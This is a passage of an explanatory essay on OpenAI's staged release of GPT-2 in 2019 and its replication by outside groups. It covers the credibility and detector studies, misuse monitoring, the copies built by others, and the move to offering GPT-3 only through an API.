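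People inside OpenAI thought similarly. Cameron told Shevlane that the company wanted to start changing publication norms "when it will seem like a big joke", so that the field would be ready when those norms mattered. OpenAI also wanted to shape the discussion before Google released something similar. In January 2019, Google researchers had listed generating long, realistic articles among the exciting uses of a related model.

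The decision prompted some of the discussion its defenders wanted. In early March, OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and non-profits, hosted a dinner about whether researchers could review risky work before publishing it. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley wrote in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* (2019) that OpenAI's decision had inspired the event.

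Minsky (2019), in *AI ethics should be a forethought, not an afterthought*, saw GPT-2 as a case of inventing first and worrying later. Several of Shevlane's interviewees doubted that researchers could do much at any stage. One said that stopping misuse was a matter for policy, and another said that people can use any technology to do harm, even a pen. A member of OpenAI's policy team disagreed, arguing that the high cost of training gives the developer an unusual chance to influence how people use a model, and that the developer loses this chance by posting the weights.

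A laboratory can practise for more dangerous models by withholding a harmless one, learning how to judge risks, whom to consult and whether its competitors will cooperate. But OpenAI gave both misuse and practice as reasons for withholding GPT-2, so researchers who dismissed the risk of misuse tended to see the practice as an excuse. They also could not use the model. A fixed release date and wider access for academics would have preserved most of the practice while restricting researchers less.

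The remaining objection is that a false alarm makes people less likely to believe the next warning. Shevlane quotes one researcher who compared overstating AI's abilities to running up credit card debt that the industry would have to repay. Another, writing in 2020 about claims of human-like AI rather than about GPT-2, warned against crying wolf. Both were predicting a loss of trust and offered no measurement of it. Clark later conceded a problem of timing. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) quotes his comparison with financial traders, who can be right about what will happen but wrong about when.

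Waiting for proof of harm also carries a risk, and Brundage told Vincent that one reason for caution was that a full release can't be undone. A developer that withholds models before it has proof will sometimes withhold one that turns out to be harmless. It can limit the damage to its credibility by stating beforehand what evidence would change its mind and when it will decide.

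## How did the staged release work, and what did its tests find?

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps between February and November 2019, studying the larger models while the public had only the smaller ones. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), which OpenAI issued in August and updated in November, gives the fullest account. Most of its fifteen authors were describing their own work, since nine were at OpenAI and five others had tested the model as outside partners.

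### Four releases in nine months

| Month in 2019 | Model | Older label | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124M | 117M | The technical paper and sampling code |
| May | 355M | 345M | Sample texts from all four models, part of the training text, a simple detector |
| August | 774M | 762M | The six-month report and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5B | 1,542M | A stronger detector and an updated report |

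The older labels come from OpenAI's miscount of the parameters. OpenAI warns in the notes to its *gpt-2* code repository that readers may still see the two smallest models under their old names.

This schedule was less planned than later accounts suggest. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had adopted a staged release "instead of releasing the full 1.5 billion model in February", and in November OpenAI referred to its "original staged release plan". But the plan dates only from the May update, which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of the company's stance. In an early version of the notes to the code, OpenAI wrote that it had released only the smallest model "for now". OpenAI may have had stages in mind before May, but it had not committed to them.

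In May, OpenAI still gave no dates for releasing the larger models. It hoped that research on bias, detection and misuse would give it the confidence to publish them "in a timely manner". It first said in August that it planned to release the full model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774M model could still change its mind.

### What OpenAI weighed

The idea behind the stages was that each release would provide evidence for the next. People would use a small model, OpenAI and others would watch what happened, and everyone would have some time to get used to machine-written text before a better version arrived. In May, OpenAI listed the factors that it had considered before releasing the 355M model:

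- how easily various kinds of users could get coherent text out of each size of model
- how much of the work a person still had to do
- how likely other groups were to build and publish something similar, and how soon
- signs of actual use, together with experts' inferences about uses that nobody could observe
- demonstrations of possible abuse, such as a version that wrote product reviews to order
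- how much demand there was for the model for beneficial purposes
- the opinions of experts and of people whom the release might affect

OpenAI did not say how much each factor counted or what result would have stopped a release, and it admitted it was still uncertain about some of the factors. It concluded that the 355M model carried more risk of misuse than the 124M model but substantially less than the full model. It also thought many other groups could already train a 355M model.

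By August, people were using GPT-2 to complete programmers' code, correct grammar, write poetry and run text games. A former OpenAI intern built one of the code tools, Deep TabNine, and trained it on about two million files from the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI took the variety of these uses as a sign that the larger models would be useful too.

Evidence about harm from one model is harder to apply to the next. People may leave a small model alone because it writes too badly to be worth misusing, so a lack of misuse is a poor guide to what they would do with a model that writes well. Abusers who know that a better version will be out in a few months may also wait for it. OpenAI therefore needed to study the larger models directly, and it wanted outsiders to do some of this work.

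### The agreement with research partners

In May, OpenAI began sharing the two largest models with selected researchers. By August it had four partner institutions. Cornell University was studying whether people believed GPT-2's writing, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies was studying how terrorists and extremists could use it. The University of Texas at Austin was studying whether detectors still worked on text from fine-tuned versions of the model, and the University of Oregon was studying bias. OpenAI gave partners the model itself, a secure interface for generating text with it, or both.

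The partners who received the model signed a legal agreement, which Solaiman and colleagues summarise. Partners paid nothing but could use the model only for purposes approved in their copy of the agreement. They could not pass the model on, use it commercially or publish anything derived from it without permission. They had to update OpenAI on their research every four weeks and submit a written report at the end. They also had to send OpenAI any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and they needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, which OpenAI could withhold only on safety grounds.

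The agreement greatly limited OpenAI's liability but put no limit on the partner's. A university that let the weights leak could in principle have faced a claim of any size, which may help explain why Solaiman and colleagues describe the negotiations as extensive.

Of the agreement's terms, the veto matters most in judging how far to trust the results. OpenAI could block research that it was partly relying on to decide whether to release the model, and the summary of the agreement mentions no outside body to settle what counts as a safety ground. The published findings do not look censored, since several were awkward for a company about to release the model, but readers would not know about any paper that OpenAI had blocked.

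The Cornell research had close ties to OpenAI. When it was published in a journal the following year as *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020), the third author was an OpenAI employee. The disclosure also states that Sarah Kreps, the Cornell professor who led the work, paid for it from her own research funds, and that OpenAI provided early access under a non-disclosure agreement.

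Four institutions were also far fewer than the Electronic Frontier Foundation had wanted when it asked for full access for academics. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that negotiating each agreement in detail would not work for large numbers of researchers. They suggested vetting people once and then letting them use several models on the same terms, much as genetics researchers do with sensitive data. They also noted that each added partner makes a leak more likely.

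The Oregon team had not finished its bias tests by November, but OpenAI ran some simpler ones itself. It gave the 774M and 1.5B models the opening of a sentence, collected at least 100 continuations and sorted them by hand. Both models usually described a "criminal" as a man and usually continued "God is" with Christian text. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the two sizes on gender, race or religion, so these tests were no particular reason to withhold the larger one.

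### Whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories

Kreps and Miles McCain, her co-author, ran two kinds of test in 2019. In the earlier kind, they gave GPT-2 the opening of a real New York Times article, had each of the three larger models write 20 continuations, and picked the three or four most readable from each batch by hand. Readers found the 355M model's stories credible about 66% of the time. The rate was around 75% for the 774M and 1.5B models, statistically similar to the rate for the real article. In August, OpenAI quoted the result for one group of readers, 72% of whom judged the GPT-2 stories credible, compared with 83% for the New York Times.

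Choosing the best stories imitates a propagandist who reads the output and discards the failures. It does not show how good a typical story is, which matters more to someone who wants to post thousands without reading them. Kreps and McCain therefore ran another test, dated October, with unselected text.

OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the same three models, all from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements and similar unwanted text. The researchers then recruited 200 people per model through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person read one story and gave it separate ratings from 1 to 4 for believability, accuracy and clarity. The researchers added the three ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10.

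| Model | Mean credibility, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|
| 355M | 6.07 |
| 774M | 6.72 |
| 1.5B | 6.91 |

If the rescaling was linear, the score is the sum of the three ratings minus 2. A mean of 6.91 corresponds to an average rating just under 3 out of 4, and a mean of 6.07 to about 2.7. So readers rated even the smallest of these models fairly well, and the highest and lowest of the three models' averages differ by about a quarter of a point per question.

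The 355M model did significantly worse than the other two. The gap of 0.19 between the 774M and 1.5B models was not statistically significant, meaning a difference this size could easily have arisen by chance with 200 readers per model. This result doesn't show that the two models were equally good, and Kreps and McCain expected a larger sample to show a real difference.

They also thought the full model's best stories were better than the 774M model's, because 19 of the full model's 200 readers gave full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774M model. That difference of five people could also be due to chance.

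Readers' comments are in some ways more revealing than their scores. One reader noticed that a 355M story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea, while another thought a story from the same model "seemed very well researched". Many people who noticed mistakes or missing sources still rated a story as credible because the events seemed plausible. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that believability mattered more to readers than accuracy. This helps explain why the scores were so close, because the larger models improved more on accuracy than on believability.

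The October test had several limitations. Every story was about the same event, a distant confrontation with North Korea, and few readers could check the details. The researchers surveyed readers for one model at a time, starting with the smallest, so the three groups answered on different occasions. Kreps and McCain reported that no reader suggested a machine had written the story, but they had asked only what people had in mind when judging its credibility, and people who do not know that a machine might be involved are unlikely to mention it.

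A credible story does not necessarily persuade people, either. In the 2020 article, Kreps and colleagues reported that reading the generated text did little to change people's views on foreign policy. That finding makes GPT-2 look less dangerous, though it was published a year after the full release. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, Kreps and McCain warned against taking too much comfort from it. They argued that the Russian agency that interfered in the 2016 US election had wanted to entrench opinions rather than change them, and that enough noise could make citizens stop listening altogether.

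### Fine-tuning on extremist writing

The Middlebury researchers, Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie, reasoned that an extremist group may not need fake news, because it can influence people by filling online discussions with commentary that suits its ideology. They collected writings from four movements (white supremacist, Marxist-Leninist, anarchist and jihadist) and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each collection.

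The resulting models quickly picked up the vocabulary and themes of their sources. The researchers had no good way to score ideology directly, so they compared the most distinctive words in each model's output and used software to group the texts by topic. Both methods mostly separated the four movements. The models sometimes lapsed. For example, the white supremacist model produced a few lines arguing against Christianity and then returned to attacking Islam. The researchers traced this to a manifesto in the training material that presented opposing arguments to refute them.

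This showed that people can fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda with a consistent point of view, but not that the propaganda would work. The researchers planned to ask experts and ordinary readers whether they could tell the generated texts from real ones, but had not yet done so when OpenAI made its decision in November. They also did not compare the cost of this method with that of copying existing extremist writing, which is plentiful and free.

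### Whether software could detect GPT-2's writing

If software could reliably identify GPT-2's output, websites could remove it and the model would be much safer to release. OpenAI began with a deliberately simple detector that looked only at how often words and pairs of words appeared in a text. The researchers tested it on an equal mix of GPT-2's output and real web pages, so guessing would have been right half the time. OpenAI published the detector's accuracy on text that GPT-2 generated by picking each word at random from its whole vocabulary, according to the probabilities it had calculated. It also published the accuracy when GPT-2 could pick only from the 40 most probable words at each step.

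| Model | Any word allowed | Only the 40 most probable words |
|---|---|---|
| 124M | 88% | 97% |
| 355M | 89% | 95% |
| 774M | 77% | 94% |
| 1.5B | 74% | 93% |

Accuracy in the middle column falls from 88% to 74% as the models get larger, with nearly all of the drop between the 355M and 774M models. The right-hand column is higher throughout because the restriction removes the rarer words that people use, which even a simple program can detect. Human judges, by contrast, found this restricted text harder to recognise than text from less restricted methods, according to work by Daphne Ippolito and others that Solaiman and colleagues cite. The simple detector was also about 15% less accurate on short passages of 500 characters, roughly a long paragraph.

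For the November release, OpenAI built a much better detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT, to tell GPT-2's output from web pages. The detector was right about 95% of the time on text from the full model, and its accuracy passed 90% once a text reached about 70 words.

This result depended on the text used to train the detector. When OpenAI trained it only on text in which each word was chosen from the 40 most probable, then tested it on text with any word allowed, it scored about 50%, no better than guessing. Training on text generated with a more varied way of choosing words largely solved this problem. But an abuser can also fine-tune the generator. OpenAI tested this with another detector, which used the original GPT-2 to calculate how probable a text was. That detector was right 83% to 85% of the time on text limited to the 40 most probable words, but its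 accuracy fell to 76% when OpenAI fine-tuned the generator on Amazon reviews.

Even 95% is much less useful than it sounds, because most text online is not from a language model. Suppose that a website receives a million posts and that a machine wrote 1% of them, or 10,000. Suppose also that a detector is right 95% of the time on each kind of post. It correctly flags 9,500 of the machine-written posts, but it also flags 5% of the 990,000 human ones, which is 49,500. Only about 16% of the flagged posts are really machine-written. In general:

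share of flags that are correct = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a))

Here p is the share of posts that a machine wrote, and a is the detector's accuracy on both machine-written and human-written posts. If a rises to 99.9%, the detector flags 9,990 posts correctly and 990 wrongly, so about 91% of the flags are correct. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a detector would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy in real use. In November, it acknowledged that 95% was too low for a detector to work by itself.

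A weak detector can still be useful if investigators apply it to a whole group of accounts instead of single posts. The Middlebury researchers found that the Grover project's existing detector missed most of the text from their fine-tuned models but almost never flagged human writing. They tested only a small sample, so the exact rates are uncertain. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector flags 2% of machine-written posts and 0.1% of human ones. Among 1,000 posts from a network of accounts, it would flag about 20 if a machine had written them all and about one if people had. Twenty flags would be good grounds for suspicion but would not identify which posts were fake.

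These experiments also bear on the argument that defenders needed the weights. Vanya Cohen, who had helped build a public copy of GPT-2, told MIT Technology Review in August that large language models were the best available tools for identifying their own output. Grover's developers had made a similar case. OpenAI's results partly contradict this, because RoBERTa detected GPT-2's text better than a GPT-2 model of the same size did. Training such a detector requires a lot of GPT-2's output but not its weights, and OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples for each model and setting in May. Researchers still need the weights to create fine-tuned versions and check whether a detector can catch their output. A determined abuser would probably use a fine-tuned version.

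OpenAI expected websites to rely mainly on other signals, such as how quickly an account writes, how many accounts share an internet address and who is connected to whom. Delip Rao had made a similar point about spam filters in February. Large platforms already used these signals against human trolls, and Solaiman and colleagues were somewhat reassured because better text would not help an account evade them.

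### Looking for misuse

OpenAI also tried to find out whether anyone was misusing the models that it had already released. Its staff watched websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns, and they consulted security experts and officials in defence and intelligence. Solaiman and colleagues divided possible abusers into three groups by skill and resources:

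- people with little skill, who might be ideologically motivated or just curious
- people who can program moderately well and might build something like a spam tool
- "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as those working for governments

OpenAI found people on the forums talking about misusing GPT-2, and a few who announced plans to do so, but nobody sharing malicious code. The talk had died down by mid-May. Those involved seemed to know little about machine learning, and OpenAI thought the press coverage in February had drawn their attention to the model. By November, OpenAI had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had started to write the software. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

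This finding is stronger evidence against the kinds of misuse that OpenAI was more likely to notice. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that amateurs are misusing the model and, separately, a 50% chance that a government is. Suppose also that watching forums would expose 90% of amateur schemes but only 5% of government ones. If the observer finds nothing, the estimated chance of misuse should fall to about 9% for amateurs but only to about 49% for a government.

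Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that the most capable groups were the most likely to have the means and motive to misuse GPT-2, that these groups were difficult to observe, and that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to fighting them. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, though not necessarily to misuse them. The finding is therefore fairly good evidence about amateurs but weak evidence about states, which Anima Anandkumar and Jeremy Howard had considered the more serious danger.

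Until November, OpenAI could observe only what people did with the smaller versions it had released, and the 774M model had been out for less than three months. A lack of visible misuse in that period cannot establish that the full model was harmless or that withholding it had prevented any misuse.

An experiment that autumn showed that large-scale automated commenting could happen without anyone discussing it on a forum. Between 26 and 30 October, Max Weiss, a Harvard student, ran a program that wrote comments on a proposed change to Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme, in Idaho and submitted them to a US government website. According to Input, the program used GPT-2. Weiss's paper, *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, reports that the program submitted 1,001 comments, more than half of all those the site received, before he stopped it and withdrew them.

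Nextgov's *How AI-powered bots could drive the conversation on pending federal regs* (2019) adds that the site blocked one of the internet addresses Weiss was using, but the others kept working. He then showed 26 comments to each of 108 people who had passed a test in recognising machine-written text, and they were right 49% of the time.

Weiss meant no harm, so his experiment does not contradict OpenAI's finding. But it was close to the astroturfing that Eric Zelikman had warned about, and Weiss, a student, did it alone with publicly available tools before OpenAI released the full model. The government website had weak defences, and a large social network would probably have noticed the pattern of submissions sooner.

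### The decision to publish the full model

OpenAI released the 1.5B model on 5 November 2019. The same day, The Next Web published *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019), whose headline still used the phrase "too dangerous to release" from February.

Of the reasons OpenAI gave, the Cornell scores had the clearest connection to the decision. The company said the scores made it more inclined to publish the full model, because that model was only slightly more credible than the 774M model that people could already download. This is the right comparison for judging how much harm one more release can add, since OpenAI could not take back the earlier ones. But it makes the August release of the 774M model the more important decision, because credibility rose more between the 355M and 774M models. OpenAI made that release about two months before the October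 test measured the gain. A developer that compares each model only with the last one can also end up releasing a dangerous model after a series of increases that each look small.

The other tests gave less support for publishing. Middlebury had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2, and OpenAI's best detector fell well short of the accuracy the company had called necessary in August. OpenAI had also said in August that a partner's findings might change its plan, but in November it did not explain why these findings had not. One possible reason is that anyone could already fine-tune the 774M model, so withholding the last model would have prevented little misuse.

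By then other developers had released larger language models than GPT-2, and OpenAI wrote that it was continuing with the stages to give the field a complete test case. Outsiders had begun to judge the experiment in August. Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, to which OpenAI belonged, told MIT Technology Review that the experiment had been useful because the debate had uncovered many subtle questions about when and how to publish risky research. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for AI had released Grover in stages too, approved of the intention but doubted the fanfare had been warranted. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the stages had achieved little because GPT-2 was so easy to replicate, but that future developers would now see staged release as an option.

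## Could others build GPT-2 while OpenAI held it back?

On 20 August 2019, OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 since February, although nobody had yet published a full-size model. Two students at Brown University did so on 22 August, just over six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2 and about two and a half months before it released the full model itself. What OpenAI's delay achieved depends partly on whether others took six months to publish a full-size model because it was hard to build or because the people who built one chose not to share it.

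### Connor Leahy's copy

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, made the attempt that drew the most attention. He had taught himself machine learning and had never worked with a model of GPT-2's type. Leahy's *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) reports that he spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. Computing power was the expensive part, and Google lent it to him for free through a programme for researchers.

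Leahy had basically given up because his first processors lacked the memory for the full model, according to Shevlane, who interviewed him. Then Google staff emailed him to ask for feedback. He mentioned what he was trying to build, and they lent him a "pod", a large cluster of Google's specialised processors. He trained the model on it for about a week and estimated the computing was worth around $43,000.

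On 6 June, Leahy announced that he would publish the weights on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. He had already posted a smaller model, which was still slightly larger than the 355M version, the biggest OpenAI had released by then.

The full-size copy turned out to be poor. His first tests had misled him, partly because he had let training text get into the test material. A week later, Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) gave corrected perplexities:

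| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

On WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 typically gave the correct word a probability of about 5.4%, and Leahy's copy gave it about 2.3%. On LAMBADA, the copy's perplexity (lower is better) was worse than the record of 99.8 that GPT-2 had beaten. Leahy doubted that the copy wrote even as well as the smallest GPT-2.

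Leahy blamed his model's faults on differences in how he had trained it. OpenAI had withheld its training code, so he had to guess at some of the settings. He also used a different training algorithm because the usual one needed too much memory. Withholding the code probably slowed him down, though perhaps not for long. Leahy thought the faults would be easy to fix. Rowan Zellers, a researcher who had just built a similar model, told Shevlane that Leahy had got nearly everything right and mainly needed more data, money and time.

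### Why Leahy did not publish

Leahy had first assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of corporate greed. The secrecy discouraged established researchers, but Leahy told Shevlane that OpenAI had turned GPT-2 into "a myth", which made copying it more attractive to him because he enjoyed anything off limits.

OpenAI responded to Leahy's announcement almost at once. Jack Clark talked with him for an hour, along with Alec Radford and Jeff Wu, who co-wrote the GPT-2 paper. Clark went into more detail about misuse than OpenAI had in its post, and discussed Russia's disinformation campaign during its annexation of Crimea. Leahy found them respectful and took the risks more seriously afterwards, but he still leaned towards publishing.

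He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make superintelligent AI safe. Shlegeris conceded that publishing the model would do little direct harm. Like Lowe, he defended OpenAI's delay as practice for the day when somebody built something much more dangerous. This persuaded Leahy immediately. On 13 June he announced in an essay, *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, that he would keep the model private, and wrote that "there need to be commonly accepted safety norms" before that day came.

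Some readers thought Leahy had given up very little, since his copy barely worked. He answered that learning of the failure had tempted him to publish after all, because most of the danger had gone. He called his decision not to publish mostly symbolic, a signal of good faith. He also thought somebody might save computing time by building a better model from his weights. His change of mind seems sincere, but nobody can know whether he would have withheld a copy that matched GPT-2. He later co-founded EleutherAI, whose *Why Release a Large Language Model* rejects delayed release as a defence against misuse.

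### Grover and the case for sharing a generator

Zellers and his colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had presented Grover in late May, having built it to write fake news so that researchers could study the threat. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) describes three versions that match GPT-2's 124M, 355M and 1.5B models in size and design. The team trained all three on 120 gigabytes of news articles, which took two weeks for the largest. Grover is easier to direct than GPT-2 because a user can give it a headline, a date and the name of a website and get an article to match. When Grover rewrote articles from propaganda websites, readers' average rating of their trustworthiness rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3.

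The Grover team published its training code, the two smaller generators and detectors of every size, but gave the largest generator only to researchers who asked for it. Zellers told Shevlane that he checked applicants by searching for their names online, which Shevlane considers very insecure. Zellers wrote in *Why We Released Grover* (The Gradient, 2019) that more than 30 research teams received the model. That was far more than OpenAI's four partner institutions, and the process involved much less paperwork. In September the team published the largest generator too, on the grounds that other large models were already public.

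Zellers thought existing generators were too weak to do much damage, because an abuser would need a lot of human labour to keep their output to the intended message. A serious adversary could also afford to train a larger model, since the biggest Grover had cost only $35,000. He thought the greater danger was that defenders would have no strong generator to study when one did.

His best evidence was an experiment that tested whether models could tell Grover's articles from real news. The researchers trained several models on 5,000 Grover articles, along with real ones. A version of Grover adapted for the task was right 92% of the time, while the best alternative reached 73%. Zellers and colleagues explain that generated text drifts away from normal writing as it gets longer, and that the usual ways of preventing this also leave traces. A model similar to the generator is good at detecting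 both.

The test favoured Grover, however. The detector and the generator were snapshots of the same training run, at 700,000 and 800,000 steps. One version of Grover also had 1.5 billion parameters, while the largest rival had 355 million, so size may explain part of the gap. In OpenAI's detector experiments later that year, by contrast, RoBERTa beat a GPT-2 model of the same size.

Publishing a generator may help defenders most against people who use that same generator, but it also makes such use easy. Zellers had a partial answer, since Grover flagged 96% of GPT-2's news articles without having trained on any. But Grover missed most of the text from the Middlebury researchers' fine-tuned models.

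### The Brown students' public copy

The two Brown students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, were studying for master's degrees and had no previous experience in language modelling. *OpenGPT-2* explains that they and their colleagues rebuilt the training text from its description in the GPT-2 paper. They took their training code from Grover and hardly changed its settings. The Grover team had at first withheld its largest generator, but its published code was enough for the two students to build a public equivalent.

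The students put the cost of training the model at about $50,000 at cloud prices, close to Jeremy Howard's February estimate. Google again provided the computing for free. Shevlane reports that the whole project used about $500,000 worth of computing because the students trained ten models with different settings, and that the first was the best. Gokaslan thought that someone willing to wait more than a month could train one for under $10,000.

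Gokaslan and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being hard to copy, and that their own success showed it was not. They reasoned that if two beginners could do it, so could many other people, including some who would never announce it. They also shared the Grover team's view of detection, so they expected the published weights to help defenders while giving determined attackers little they could not already get.

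They had emailed GPT-2's authors for technical advice but got no reply, and they did not contact OpenAI's policy team. Google's staff asked them to release the model quietly, because Leahy's announcement had attracted more attention than Google wanted.

OpenGPT-2 was close to the original. Gokaslan and colleagues reported similar perplexities on most datasets, and Shevlane describes the scores as generally slightly worse than the full GPT-2's but better than the 774M model's. OpenAI had released the 774M model two days earlier, so OpenGPT-2 was only a modest improvement on what anyone could already download. The students' reconstruction of the training text may have been their more lasting contribution, since OpenAI never released the original text in full. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that people were still downloading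 the reconstruction nearly 500,000 times a month.

### Which other developers held back

Other developers trained models of about GPT-2's size or larger in 2019, and they made different choices about the weights:

| Developer | Model | Largest size | Announced | Weights of the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | Grover | 1.5B | May | Public from September |
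| Connor Leahy | GPT-2 copy | 1.5B | June | Withheld |
| Facebook and Harvard researchers | Model for a study of detection | 1.4B | June | Withheld |
| Nvidia | Megatron | 8.3B | August | Withheld |
| Brown University students | OpenGPT-2 | 1.5B | August | Public at once |
| Salesforce | CTRL | 1.6B | September | Public at once |
| Google | T5 | 11B | October | Public at once |

Two smaller companies explicitly followed OpenAI's schedule. Hugging Face said in May that it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. In August, AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, published only a 345M version of its text generator.

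Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, credited OpenAI with influencing Hugging Face, AI21, Leahy and the Grover team. Their reasons for holding back suggest that few of them shared OpenAI's view of the danger. A Hugging Face employee told Shevlane that the company had borrowed from OpenAI's work, so publishing first would have been unfair, and that it expected OpenAI to release the model soon anyway. AI21 thought people were exaggerating the risk of fake news, but held back out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about it. Zellers, of the Grover team, did not want to "rub people the wrong way".

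A senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that Nvidia had withheld Megatron's weights to avoid bad publicity. Nvidia did publish the training code, which suited its business of selling the processors needed to run it. Gokaslan thought a high school student with enough money could use that code to train a model. Microsoft withheld even less. When its researchers published a chatbot model later that year, they left out a small piece of code needed to produce replies, and one of them linked to replacements that other people had written.

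Salesforce broke most clearly with OpenAI's approach by publishing its CTRL model in full. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that takes a code for the kind of text the user wants, such as a product review or a post from a particular Reddit forum. This made it easier to direct than GPT-2, whose unpredictability some researchers had given as a reason not to fear it. Salesforce asked users not to promote violence or hate, but acknowledged that the request had no legal force. Like OpenAI, it reviewed the risks before publishing. It consulted the Partnership on AI, and Solaiman and colleagues list its decision among the early trials of the partnership's work on publication norms.

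T5 was much larger than GPT-2 but challenged OpenAI's policy less than its size suggests, because Google trained it mainly to fill in missing stretches of text. That training suits tasks like translation and summarising better than writing long articles.

### What the delay bought

Critics could reasonably conclude that withholding GPT-2 had been pointless. The Grover team built a comparable model between April and late May, about as quickly as Zachary Lipton had predicted in February. Governments could also easily afford to build one. Gokaslan and Cohen added that a delay lets attackers who train their own copy get a large model before most other people.

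In August, OpenAI concluded more hopefully that coordination was "difficult, but possible". More than five groups had built the model, and none had published it at full size. Lipton had not accounted for the possibility that they would choose to keep their copies private.

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that a malicious person had to wait about four to seven months to download a model like the full GPT-2. The delay mattered only for people who could run a finished model but could not train one, and OpenAI's monitoring had found few of them with serious plans. The delay also gave researchers time to test the larger models, though OpenAI and its partners finished some of the most useful work, including Cornell's test with unselected stories and the RoBERTa detector, after OpenGPT-2 was public.

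The restraint was also fragile, because one group could make the model public even if all the others held back. Suppose each group able to build a model has an 80% chance of keeping it private, and the groups decide independently. The chance that all of them hold back is about 33% with five groups (0.8⁵) and about 11% with ten. The groups in 2019 influenced one another, so the real odds may have been better, but each new group that learned to build GPT-2 still made publication more likely.

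Google could have slowed these efforts through its cloud programme. Leahy, the Brown students, the Grover team and Salesforce all trained their models on Google's processors. Shevlane thinks Google had a commercial reason to help, since papers on large models advertised its hardware against Nvidia's. Google was giving some researchers the means to copy GPT-2 while OpenAI was trying to persuade researchers to be cautious.

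By November, Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy, or "security through obscurity", was no longer a valid strategy for GPT-2. OpenAI had already described the method and released the smaller models, so motivated people could reproduce the full model. The senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision to release it.

The main remaining barrier was the cost of training, which has since almost disappeared. Willison (2026) quotes an estimate by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. By January 2026, Karpathy could spend $73 and about three hours to train a model that scored higher than GPT-2 on a set of standard tests. Larger models take longer to become affordable for students and small companies, and Shevlane notes that GPT-3 needed at least ten times as much computation as GPT-2.

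## Why did OpenAI offer GPT-3 only through an API?

OpenAI launched its API on 11 June 2020, seven months after it published the full GPT-2. It gave three reasons for not publishing GPT-3's weights: it needed the revenue, few organisations could run such a large model, and it could respond to misuse only if it controlled access. Revenue is a reason to keep the weights private for as long as people will pay to use the model. A delay or a restricted release could have addressed much of the concern about misuse, and the difficulty of running GPT-3 is hardly a reason to withhold it.

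### A new need for money

On 11 March 2019, less than a month after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI set up a profit-making company. OpenAI (2019) explained that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing power and staff, and that it wanted to raise capital without giving up its mission. It called the new company "capped-profit" because investors and employees could earn only a limited return. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in, so $10 million could become no more than $1 billion. Anything above the cap would go to the original non-profit, whose board controlled the company. (According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the company became a public benefit corporation in October 2025.)

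OpenAI did not plan to sell anything at that point. It wrote that it could do the most good by developing new technology, "not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after building safe artificial general intelligence.

That July, Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. In the announcement, OpenAI (2019) said that building a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs but "would mean changing our focus", so it intended to license some of its technology instead. Microsoft would be the preferred partner for bringing that technology to market, according to the joint press release (Microsoft, 2019).

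OpenAI launched a product less than eleven months later. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product* (Vanian, 2020) that he did not think the company could succeed in its mission without launching products along the way. He compared OpenAI to Walt Disney, who said he made money to make more films.

The need for money does not by itself explain why OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights. It published three of the four GPT-2 models after it set up the capped-profit company, and two of those after Microsoft had invested. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, had already written in a 2016 email that "it will make sense to start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI (Fortune, 2024). He meant that OpenAI need not share the science, but with GPT-3 it shared much of the science in a long paper and withheld the weights.

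### What GPT-3 could do that GPT-2 could not

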